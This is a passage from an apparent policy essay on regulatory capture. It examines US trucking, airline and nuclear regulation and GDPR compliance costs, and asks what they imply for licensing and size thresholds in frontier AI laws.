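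Kafoglis's *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* adds large shippers and the ICC itself to the list of the law's supporters. Unemployed people had been buying trucks and cutting rates to find work. Supporters presented controls on prices and entry partly as a safety measure, saying that this "destructive competition" led operators to neglect maintenance and drive for too long.

Existing truckers could keep their routes if they documented their earlier service. According to Moore, about 89,000 applied and the ICC approved fewer than a third, with considerable restrictions. A newcomer needed a certificate showing that "public convenience and necessity" required the service, usually for particular goods on a particular route. The ICC refused the newcomer if another carrier already provided the service or offered to.

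Truckers also had to file their rates thirty days in advance, which let competitors read them and protest. The ICC normally suspended a protested rate while it investigated. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted carriers from antitrust law when they set rates together. The ICC's jurisdiction kept growing, and by the mid-1970s it covered about 18,000 carriers, brokers and freight forwarders (Diederich, 2015).

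The ICC denied that it restricted entry much, since it approved more than 80 per cent of applications. Kafoglis showed why this figure was misleading. Most of the approvals were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory. The figure also left out truckers who never applied. Lawyers probably told many who wanted to compete directly with an existing carrier not to apply, because they would have failed a test that protected existing carriers from financial injury.

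### What the trucking controls cost

The ICC rarely granted useful permits, so truckers bought them from one another, and the prices measure how much protection was worth. In an example from Kafoglis, a trucker would accept a return of 10 per cent a year on a fleet worth $80,000, but regulated rates yield 12 per cent. The extra $1,600 a year is worth $16,000 to an investor who requires 10 per cent, so the permit that secures it should sell for about that much. If rates were competitive, the permit would be worth almost nothing.

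In 43 sales between 1967 and 1971, truckers received $3.8 million for permits that had cost them less than $0.8 million an average of ten years earlier. In 1976 Associated Transport received $20.6 million at auction for permits it had valued at $976,000 in its accounts. These samples are small, however, and include only permits that their holders chose to sell. Joskow and Rose (1987), in *The Effects of Economic Regulation*, a survey of the research, add that a buyer may pay for a permit because it completes a network of routes, and that many sales bundled permits with other assets. They consider the exact values unreliable but still see strong evidence that regulation raised rates.

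Farm products provided a more direct test of how regulation affected rates. Congress had exempted them from the ICC's control under pressure from farmers. In the 1950s the courts decided that the exemption also covered frozen fruit and vegetables, fresh poultry and frozen poultry, so truckers could carry these goods at any price. Rates fell by 19 per cent for frozen fruit and vegetables, about a third for fresh poultry and 36 per cent for frozen poultry. Shippers also reported faster and more flexible service.

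Other comparisons show smaller effects. Joskow and Rose report that revenue per unit of freight was about 7 per cent lower in Canadian provinces without trucking regulation, and that rates inside Florida fell by about 14 per cent when the state deregulated. Provinces that choose to regulate may differ from those that do not, which could bias the Canadian figure in either direction. The farm exemptions are better evidence because they depended on how a court defined products such as frozen chicken, which had little to do with the state of the trucking industry.

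Owners shared the gains from regulation with unionized drivers. The ICC judged requests for higher rates largely by comparing carriers' operating costs with their revenues, so a company that paid higher wages could use them to justify a rate increase. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers earned 50 per cent more than other drivers under regulation and less than 30 per cent more afterwards. She estimated that union workers lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Union drivers at companies that combined many small shipments kept more of their advantage than those who carried full loads. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, found that owners lost too, with announcements of deregulation cutting the value of trucking companies by between 8 and 19 per cent.

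The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 shifted the burden of proof from applicants, who had been required to show that a new service was necessary, to objectors, who now had to show that it would harm the public. The number of licensed carriers rose from 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 by 1990, and permits that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars became almost worthless. Moore, who wanted the remaining controls removed, reports that revenue per ton on full truckloads fell by 22 per cent between 1979–80 and 1986. The recession of 1981–82 and cheaper fuel may explain part of that fall, but the collapse in permit prices is hard to explain except by easier entry.

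The ICC did much less for the railways' profits. According to estimates collected by Joskow and Rose, railways earned roughly 2 per cent on their assets under regulated rates, and on most plausible assumptions their average rates would have risen without regulation. So by the 1970s the commission was holding truck rates up and rail rates down. Railways had lobbied to bring trucks under the ICC, but truckers gained more from it.

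### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Unlike the early truckers, airlines openly asked for federal regulation. Their spokesman told Congress in 1938 that the industry needed the Civil Aeronautics bill to survive. The public showed little interest. The Act, passed that year, required airlines flying between states to hold a certificate naming their routes. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) also approved fares, paid subsidies, controlled mergers and decided whether an airline could stop serving a town.

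The airlines already flying in 1938 received certificates for their existing routes. The largest became the "trunk" airlines, which flew between the big cities, and the CAB never added another. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled interstate service and approved none. One obstacle was that applicants had to demonstrate a proven ability to provide the service, which no new airline could do, according to *The Regulated Era 1938-1978* on the enthusiast-run site Yesterday's Airlines. The CAB did license smaller "local service" airlines for minor routes, many of which needed a subsidy.

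Even established airlines found it hard to expand. For almost six years the CAB would not hear any application to change an airline's routes, according to Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the agency and helped to dismantle its controls (Kahn, in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*).

This history supports one part of the case against early rules. Commercial flying was a small, young industry in 1938, and the law protected the companies already in it for forty years. If Congress had waited until the 1950s, more airlines would probably have been flying and received certificates. But even in 1938, a law that registered existing airlines without closing the market to others would not have protected them in this way.

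### Regulated and unregulated fares

The CAB had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state. California and Texas were large enough to support such airlines, so economists could compare their fares with the CAB's. Michael Levine, a legal scholar, made the first influential comparison in 1965. He found that a passenger could fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $11.43, while the cheapest fare between Boston and Washington, about 60 miles farther, was $24.65. Levine returned to the subject in the 1970s, when the California fare had reached $22.50. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, he concluded unequivocally that it did not.

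Fares in Texas followed a similar pattern. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy found in 1975 that Southwest Airlines charged about $23 between Dallas and Houston on weekdays and about $14 at night and on weekends. The CAB's fare between Las Vegas and Los Angeles, almost exactly the same distance, was about $29. In *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, Jordan (1975) estimated that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they would have been without regulation.

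Some of the difference had other causes. Los Angeles to San Francisco was one of the busiest routes in the world, so an airline could fill its planes there more easily than on most interstate routes. California's weather caused fewer delays, and the local airlines handled fewer passengers with connecting flights and luggage to transfer. The state markets were also partly regulated. California's utilities commission had to approve fares and, from 1965, new airlines, while Southwest needed a certificate from the Texas authorities. Joskow and Rose warn in general against treating such markets as unregulated, because they may have a different regulator.

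The economist Theodore Keeler dealt with part of this problem in 1972 by estimating what it would cost an efficient airline to fly interstate routes, which let him account for differences between routes. He too found that regulated fares were too high. George Douglas and James Miller found the same in 1975 and explained where much of the money went. Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, which left more seats empty. Passengers got departures closer to the time they wanted and a better chance of a seat at short notice, but this convenience cost more than it was worth to them.

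This also explains why protection did not make the airlines rich. By Kahn's figures, the trunk airlines earned only about 3 per cent a year on their shareholders' money in the first half of the 1970s. An entry barrier can therefore cost customers a good deal even when the protected companies make little profit.

Congress freed most airline fares and routes in 1978, so the earlier predictions could be checked. In the studies that Joskow and Rose reviewed, average fares rose less than costs and less than the CAB's formula would have allowed. By one estimate, deregulation would have made discount fares in 1977 15 per cent lower but ordinary coach fares 10 per cent higher. These effects are smaller than the comparisons with California had suggested. Fares were lowest where new low-cost airlines had entered. By 1987, Joskow and Rose feared that mergers might reverse some of the gains.

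### Were the agencies captured?

The Act of 1887 does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires proof that an industry deliberately shifted policy away from the public interest. The Act favoured some railways, but it also favoured shippers in places with only one line, whom it was supposed to protect. Congress also banned the pools that the railways wanted to keep.

Trucking comes closer to being a case of capture. The public had an interest in cheap and reliable freight, and the farm exemptions show that regulation made freight more expensive and worse. There is also evidence of the industry's intentions. Its main association campaigned for federal control once it had lost its own codes, and truckers later gained an antitrust exemption for setting rates together. It is harder to say how much of this regulation the industry caused. Railways, state regulators and the ICC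 also wanted trucking regulated, and in the Depression many politicians sincerely believed that price wars were ruining the economy. The law might have passed without the truckers, though perhaps not in a form that suited them so well.

There is strong evidence of how airline regulation affected fares and entry, but weak evidence of why the CAB regulated as it did. The airlines asked for the 1938 law, but that does not explain why the CAB turned newcomers away for the next forty years. Its members may have believed that new competitors would weaken the industry they had to develop. They also refused to hear route applications from the airlines they were supposedly serving. After deregulation, Levine suggested in *Revisionism Revised?* that bad regulation might result from mistakes and not be an inevitable result of democratic politics. Congress had just deregulated airlines, trucking and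 several other industries, and an industry in full control of its regulator should have been able to prevent that.

Richard Posner, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, gave another explanation in *Taxation by Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulators often let a company overcharge some customers so that it can serve others at a loss, which works like a tax and a subsidy that no legislature has to vote for. Regulators then also keep competitors out, because a newcomer would take only the profitable customers, whose payments cover the losses on the rest.

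Airline fares fit this pattern. Under the CAB, fares were too high for the cost of the service on long, busy routes and too low on short, quiet ones, and after deregulation they moved as Posner's theory would predict. So part of what some passengers overpaid subsidised others, but part paid for empty seats. Small towns also did not need such an expensive system. When the major airlines left them, commuter airlines took over with smaller planes and more frequent flights, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation. The institute concedes that the planes may have been less comfortable and less safe, and that many of the new operators were barely profitable.

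Posner's reply is weaker for trucking. Service to small communities improved after 1980, by Moore's account, and the high price of permits shows that many truckers were not spending all their extra income on serving unprofitable customers. Posner's argument still makes it harder to say where the public interest lay, because one could reasonably defend cheap flights from small towns as a public benefit.

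### Price and entry controls compared with safety rules

Almost all of this evidence concerns economic regulation, meaning control over prices and over who may enter a market. Safety regulation is separate, although the same agency may do both. The CAB wrote aviation safety rules until 1958, when Congress moved that work to a new agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress also moved the ICC's safety work to the Department of Transportation in 1966, as Counsel Stack's *Interstate Commerce Commission* notes.

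Congress opened the airline market to competition by ending most economic regulation, but it kept the safety rules, which outlived the CAB. In 1993, Kahn quoted a federal commission's observation that an airline still needed a controller's approval for "virtually everything" it did, from leaving the gate to changing its flight path. The FAA also continued to certify aircraft and airlines.

The fatal accident rate for large trucks fell by 40 per cent between 1978 and 1989, although the trucking industry association and the drivers' union, the Teamsters, claimed that deregulation had made the roads more dangerous. Roads and vehicles were improving in those years, so the fall can't be attributed to easier entry, but the figures don't support the claim that safety had depended on keeping newcomers out. Moore cites a Californian study in which safety depended on the number of inspections, not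 on economic regulation.

The analogy with AI is limited because neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets the price of an AI model or decides how many companies may build one. But a licensing agency of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 would control entry, and the trucking law of 1935 shows that people can use safety to justify keeping competitors out. The risk would depend largely on what an applicant had to prove. The FAA asks whether an airline can fly safely, whereas the CAB also asked whether the public needed another airline, and it let existing airlines argue that it did not. Existing airlines cannot block a competitor's safety certificate by offering to fly the route themselves, though the certificate may be expensive to obtain.

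## Atomic energy: a regulator told to promote its industry

The railway, trucking and airline agencies mostly controlled prices and entry. Nuclear power is a better test of what happens to safety rules, because from 1954 until the end of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible both for making reactors safe and for persuading companies to build them. It delayed or softened several safety and environmental requirements. But "capture" may be the wrong word, because the AEC was often more enthusiastic about nuclear power than the companies were.

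### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), mainly to run the weapons programme. It kept nuclear technology secret and gave the government a near monopoly on it, so there was no commercial industry to regulate. A new Act in 1954 let private companies in and gave the AEC three tasks: continue making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that a single agency could not reconcile these tasks. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work.

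Officials were in a hurry in 1954 because they feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in what one AEC commissioner called a "nuclear power race". A shortage of electricity had little to do with it. Most utilities were cautious, since nuclear plants would cost much more than coal plants. The AEC therefore offered them research in its own laboratories and free use of nuclear fuel for seven years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, kept threatening to have the government build reactors itself if companies did not. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, said his great fear was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

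In Walker and Wellock's account, the AEC's staff wrote careful safety rules using the best science of the time. But officials could see whether companies were building reactors, while the risk of an accident could not yet be measured. They found it easier to assume that the safety questions would resolve themselves.

They did so in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was much more complex than the water-cooled ones in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not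 yet decided whether to grant the permit. The commissioners approved the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". They refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report.

The commissioners could point out that the company had agreed to carry out tests and needed a second licence before it could run the reactor. But by then the company would have spent a great deal on construction, which would make it harder to refuse the licence.

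### The liability cap of 1957

The companies pressed hard for protection from the cost of an accident. Private insurers would cover $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other industry, but a serious accident could cost more. General Electric told Congress that without a government scheme it would stop work on a plant it was building. Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at its plant near New York.

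Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. The act added $500 million of government cover, which in effect capped compensation at $560 million unless Congress voted for more. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure more or less arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check".

A made-up example shows how the cap affects safety. Suppose an accident would do $5 billion of damage to the public and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $50,000 a year. Private insurance covers $600 of that, the government covers $5,000, and the victims bear the remaining $44,400. A device that prevented the accident for $10,000 a year would be well worth its price, but the owner would have little reason to buy it except to protect the plant. Safety therefore depends more on the regulator under a cap.

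The 1957 Act is the clearest case from this period of an industry getting what it asked for. But it was a subsidy meant to draw more companies in, so it didn't keep anyone out as a trucking permit did. It also made licensing stricter. Anderson, angry about the breeder permit, added clauses that gave the safeguards committee a basis in law, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all of these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance.

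### Calvert Cliffs

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, and the AEC could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and their caseload by about 600 per cent. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

The AEC was therefore wary of new duties. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their activities affected the environment. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, to have its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if someone raised them, and to put off any such review until March 1971. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland. In July 1971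 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made "a mockery of the Act".

The AEC's position suited the utilities, but its officials had reasons of their own. They believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and they had too few staff for their existing work. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. In October Schlesinger told industry groups not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

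### The hearings on emergency cooling

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. The AEC had long relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in any radiation. In 1967, a task force reported that a melting core in one of the large new reactors might break through the building. Public safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. The AEC had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from that project to breeder reactors.

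In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how emergency cooling systems would behave, but they did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed in many ways from a power reactor.

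The AEC tried to conceal the results, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's national laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

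The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings opened early in 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. They also revealed how far the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim criteria. The final rule made a few small but important changes to those criteria.

The strongest evidence that promotion affected the AEC's safety decisions is that officials withheld worrying test results, partly because they feared licensing delays and partly because they wanted Congress to fund the breeder reactor. But they did not give the industry everything it wanted, since the interim criteria limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which would force some utilities to run their plants at lower power.

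### The split of 1974

By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congressional staff had considered splitting development and regulation between separate agencies after the breeder dispute of 1956 but advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people would take purely regulatory jobs. A split gained support as both the industry and its opponents became unhappy with the AEC. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. Congress gave the AEC's development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

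The split removed a conflict of interest, but the new agency still had a lot to learn about how reactors fail. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, who could not tell clearly from their instruments what was happening in the reactor, drastically reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe. Similar valve and cooling problems had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports.

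### How the light-water reactor won

Most of the world's nuclear plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. In the mid-1950s, however, no design had clearly emerged as the best, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

The economist Robin Cowan explained how light water reactors came to dominate the market in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap electricity. Westinghouse learned to build such reactors at public expense, and the first large civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of this naval work. Light water therefore had a head start when utilities began to buy reactors, and each order increased its lead because builders learn from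 every plant.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the first light-water plant costs $100 million and the first gas-cooled plant $110 million. Each time the number of plants of one type doubles, the cost of building another falls by 10 per cent for light water and 15 per cent for gas. If utilities built eight of each, the eighth light-water plant would cost about $73 million and the eighth gas-cooled plant about $68 million. But the first buyer chooses light water because it is $10 million cheaper. After eight light-water plants, a utility can build another for about $73 million or pay $110 million for the first gas-cooled one. No utility has a reason to switch, though all of them might have been better off with gas.

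The manufacturers then sold plants at a loss to speed this up. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete light-water plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed price of $66 million. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to attract other buyers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities ordered 72 reactors from 1965 to 1968, nearly all of them light-water.

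*Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that the choice depended more on outside circumstances than on the technology itself. But nobody built enough of the other designs to find out whether any of them would have been better.

Early safety rules did not cause this lock-in. The AEC issued its main licensing rules, called Part 50, in 1956, but for years its staff judged reactors case by case because they knew too little to write general standards and wanted companies to try different designs. The AEC added detailed requirements later, when light-water plants already filled the market, and wrote them with those plants in mind. The emergency cooling rule, for example, deals with a core that loses its water. Developers of other designs then had to ask for exemptions. The AEC itself favoured the breeder. If Congress had waited ten years to regulate reactors, the Navy's choice and the manufacturers'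 discounts would still have given light water an advantage.

### Part 53

In 2019 Congress directed the NRC to write licensing rules suited to any kind of reactor, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, seventy years after Part 50. The NRC (2026) acknowledged that Part 50 was "built around light-water reactor technology" and said that applicants under Part 53 would no longer need exemptions from requirements written for that technology. Part 53 prescribes fewer methods than the older rules and relies more on analysis of each plant's risks. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that companies can still apply under Part 50 or Part 52, a one-step process that dates from 1989.

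The NRC is still changing its rules. In October 2026 it amended Parts 50 and 53 so that applicants can use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A broader proposal from July contains 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count, and would amend Part 53 only months after it took effect.

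### Too lenient or too strict?

Many people in the industry believe American regulators held nuclear power back. The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, largely agrees. He said the July proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC (2026)). The NRC also wants to remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its rules. The phrase describes how far plants must reduce radiation, and Nieh argued that it creates an "open ended" expectation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

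Some historical evidence supports this view. In 1971 the AEC proposed to cut the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100. Two scientists had claimed that radiation at the existing limits could cause thousands of cancers a year. Most radiation experts thought the risk was far smaller, but the AEC wanted to reassure the public and add a margin of safety.

But regulation was only one cause of the industry's decline. A 1984 congressional study, quoted in the National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992), also listed uncertain demand for electricity, very high capital costs, operating problems and public opposition as causes. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island and the stricter rules that followed it. The companies also caused some of the earlier delays. In the late 1960s they applied to build plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when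 they had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less, which raised unanswered safety questions.

If the AEC was too lenient, the result looks like corrosive capture, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires that the industry caused the leniency. Congress had ordered the AEC to promote nuclear power, and the Joint Committee pushed it to go faster while many utilities were hesitant. A government can get much the same result as capture by telling a regulator to promote the industry it oversees, and keeping lobbyists away would not prevent it.

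If the NRC was too strict, the nuclear industry as a whole had not captured it. Rules written for light-water reactors could still have protected the companies that built them from rivals with other designs. Such a barrier to entry would count as capture only if those companies had sought or defended the rules to keep rivals out. The history suggests a simpler explanation, that regulators wrote rules for the reactors they were licensing at the time.

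Each complaint could be right about a different period, and the first may help explain the second. Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC destroyed public trust in itself through its handling of emergency cooling, radiation and the environment. This complicates Jack Clark's hope that modest early rules would spare AI the restrictive regulation that nuclear power faced. Nuclear power had early rules too, but by the 1970s much of the public no longer trusted the agency that enforced them.

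The same dispute returned in May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to expand American nuclear capacity and requires the NRC to finish licensing decisions within 12 to 18 months. Three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), warn in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* that the White House's changes could have dangerous consequences. They note that Congress created the NRC to separate regulation from promotion. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* lists other threats to the NRC's independence, including the removal of a commissioner and an official's instruction to "rubber-stamp" designs that the Department of Energy had already approved.

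Demand for AI adds to the pressure. The orders also require the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI adoption.

In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would limit reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new designs and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A first-of-its-kind reactor would still get a review, as would a design like the 1956 breeder, on which the AEC overrode the committee's warning. Speeding up routine cases need not weaken the NRC. Giving the White House more control over the agency is riskier, and it was not necessary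 to end the bias towards light-water reactors, since Congress had ordered that reform six years before the executive order.

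## Compliance costs and rules limited to the largest developers

The transport agencies kept newcomers out by refusing them permits. A law that requires no permits can also shield large firms, because complying with it costs money. If every firm has to spend about the same amount, a large firm can spread the cost over many more sales. Many critics of early AI laws have this in mind when they say regulation protects incumbents.

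### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose a law makes every AI developer hire a safety team and publish reports, at a cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $5 billion and 10 per cent for a firm that takes in $50 million. The cost would barely affect the larger firm but might take the smaller one's entire profit. If both firms instead paid 0.1 per cent of revenue, the smaller one would pay $50,000.

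Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, simulated a start-up with $2 million in revenue and a firm with $20 million, each with fixed compliance costs of $200,000. Tripling those costs cut the start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent, but the larger firm's only from 22 to 20 per cent. Wu and Liu chose these figures, so the simulation illustrates how fixed costs affect smaller firms more, but doesn't show how large actual compliance costs are.

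Compliance costs are rarely completely fixed. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys of what companies spent on the EU's data protection law, with estimates ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. The large companies spent about 41 times as much, so compliance took a smaller share of their revenue only if their revenue was more than 41 times as large.

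A large firm may welcome a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains that a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if its competitors' costs rise by more and the market price rises as a result. The firm does not have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

Suppose the $5 billion firm sells 500 million units at $10 each, and the $50 million firm sells 5 million. The $5 million duty adds one cent to the large firm's cost per unit and $1 to the small firm's. If several small firms leave the market and the price rises by ten cents, the large firm gains nine cents a unit, or $45 million a year, as long as its sales don't fall. If nobody leaves and the price stays the same, it loses $5 million. The strategy therefore works only if the small firms were holding the price down.

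### Evidence from European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best case for studying these effects in the technology industry. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to firms of all sizes that handle personal data about people in the EU. These firms must limit the data they use, keep it secure, and let people see, correct or delete it. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

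Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used about 15 per cent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, so the vendor market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

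Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors and from 348 to 436 in advertising. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this measure, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6 per cent.

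By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust their short-run figures more than these later ones because websites had been adding vendors for years and the GDPR reached so many sites outside Europe that there was no clean comparison group. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020. Concentration may have fallen back because the law's effect was temporary, or because website owners noticed that regulators were not enforcing it.

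The study does not test the fixed-cost argument directly. It shows that websites dropped small vendors, not that small vendors left because they could not afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have thought large vendors offered better products or less legal risk. Large vendors would then benefit from their reputation, which can happen even where compliance is cheap.

A better-known study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and new app releases fell by 47 per cent.

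Janßen and colleagues reason that a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced what developers could earn from targeted advertising, so some apps were no longer worth launching. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so the apps they did not launch included some that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers estimated that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

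Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google had begun its first large clear-out of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar drop, although the GDPR applied there too. Europe also produced less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue.

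This objection is strong enough that the one-third figure should not be used as an estimate of the GDPR's effect. The developers' own answers are more reliable. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But these answers do not show that large developers gained.

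Later research has looked at firms outside advertising and apps. Demirer and colleagues used data from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26 per cent less data than expected from the comparison. They estimated that the law had raised the cost of using data by 22 per cent on average, and by less for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

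In *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a critical review of the research, Martin and von Grafenstein rejected an earlier version of that estimate. They pointed out that manufacturers had cut their data storage the most, although the law should have affected software and service companies more. The boom in American AI investment could explain much of the gap.

Estimates of lost profit have also changed considerably. The working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) reported that profits fell by 8 per cent among firms exposed to the law and by almost twice that among small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. In the version Frey and Presidente published in 2024, technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent and their sales did not fall.

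By contrast, *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) found that the GDPR significantly reduced concentration among social media companies between 2015 and 2020, with a stronger effect on the large ones. This may be because the law limits what companies can do with data, which affects those with the most data more.

Even so, most of the research suggests that small firms fared worse. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a review by the French data protection regulator, calls this difference by size one of the main findings. CNIL enforces the law and would have reason to play down such a result. CNIL also argues that critics cannot complain of both heavy compliance costs and weak enforcement in the same country. Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has harmed innovation on balance and that younger and smaller firms are among the worst affected, though most of the measured effects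 are small.

In surveys of German companies, about 80 per cent named legal uncertainty as a main difficulty. The cost of resolving that uncertainty is almost entirely fixed, because a lawyer charges about the same for an opinion on a vague clause whether the client has ten employees or ten thousand.

### How a size threshold reverses the arithmetic

Unlike the GDPR, which applies to firms of every size, an AI law could cover only the largest developers. If the $5 million duty applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the firm with $50 million would pay nothing, while the firm with $5 billion would still pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The small firm would then have a slight advantage.

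A fixed compliance cost equal to 1 per cent of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue is only 0.1 per cent for a firm with $5 billion. Limiting the rules to developers above a threshold therefore protects newcomers, but it leaves the heaviest relative burden on a mid-sized firm that has just become a serious challenger. How much this matters depends on the size of the cost and how many firms are near the threshold.

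The three American state laws on frontier AI apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but impose most of their duties only on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

| Law | Who owes the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
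|---|---|---|---|
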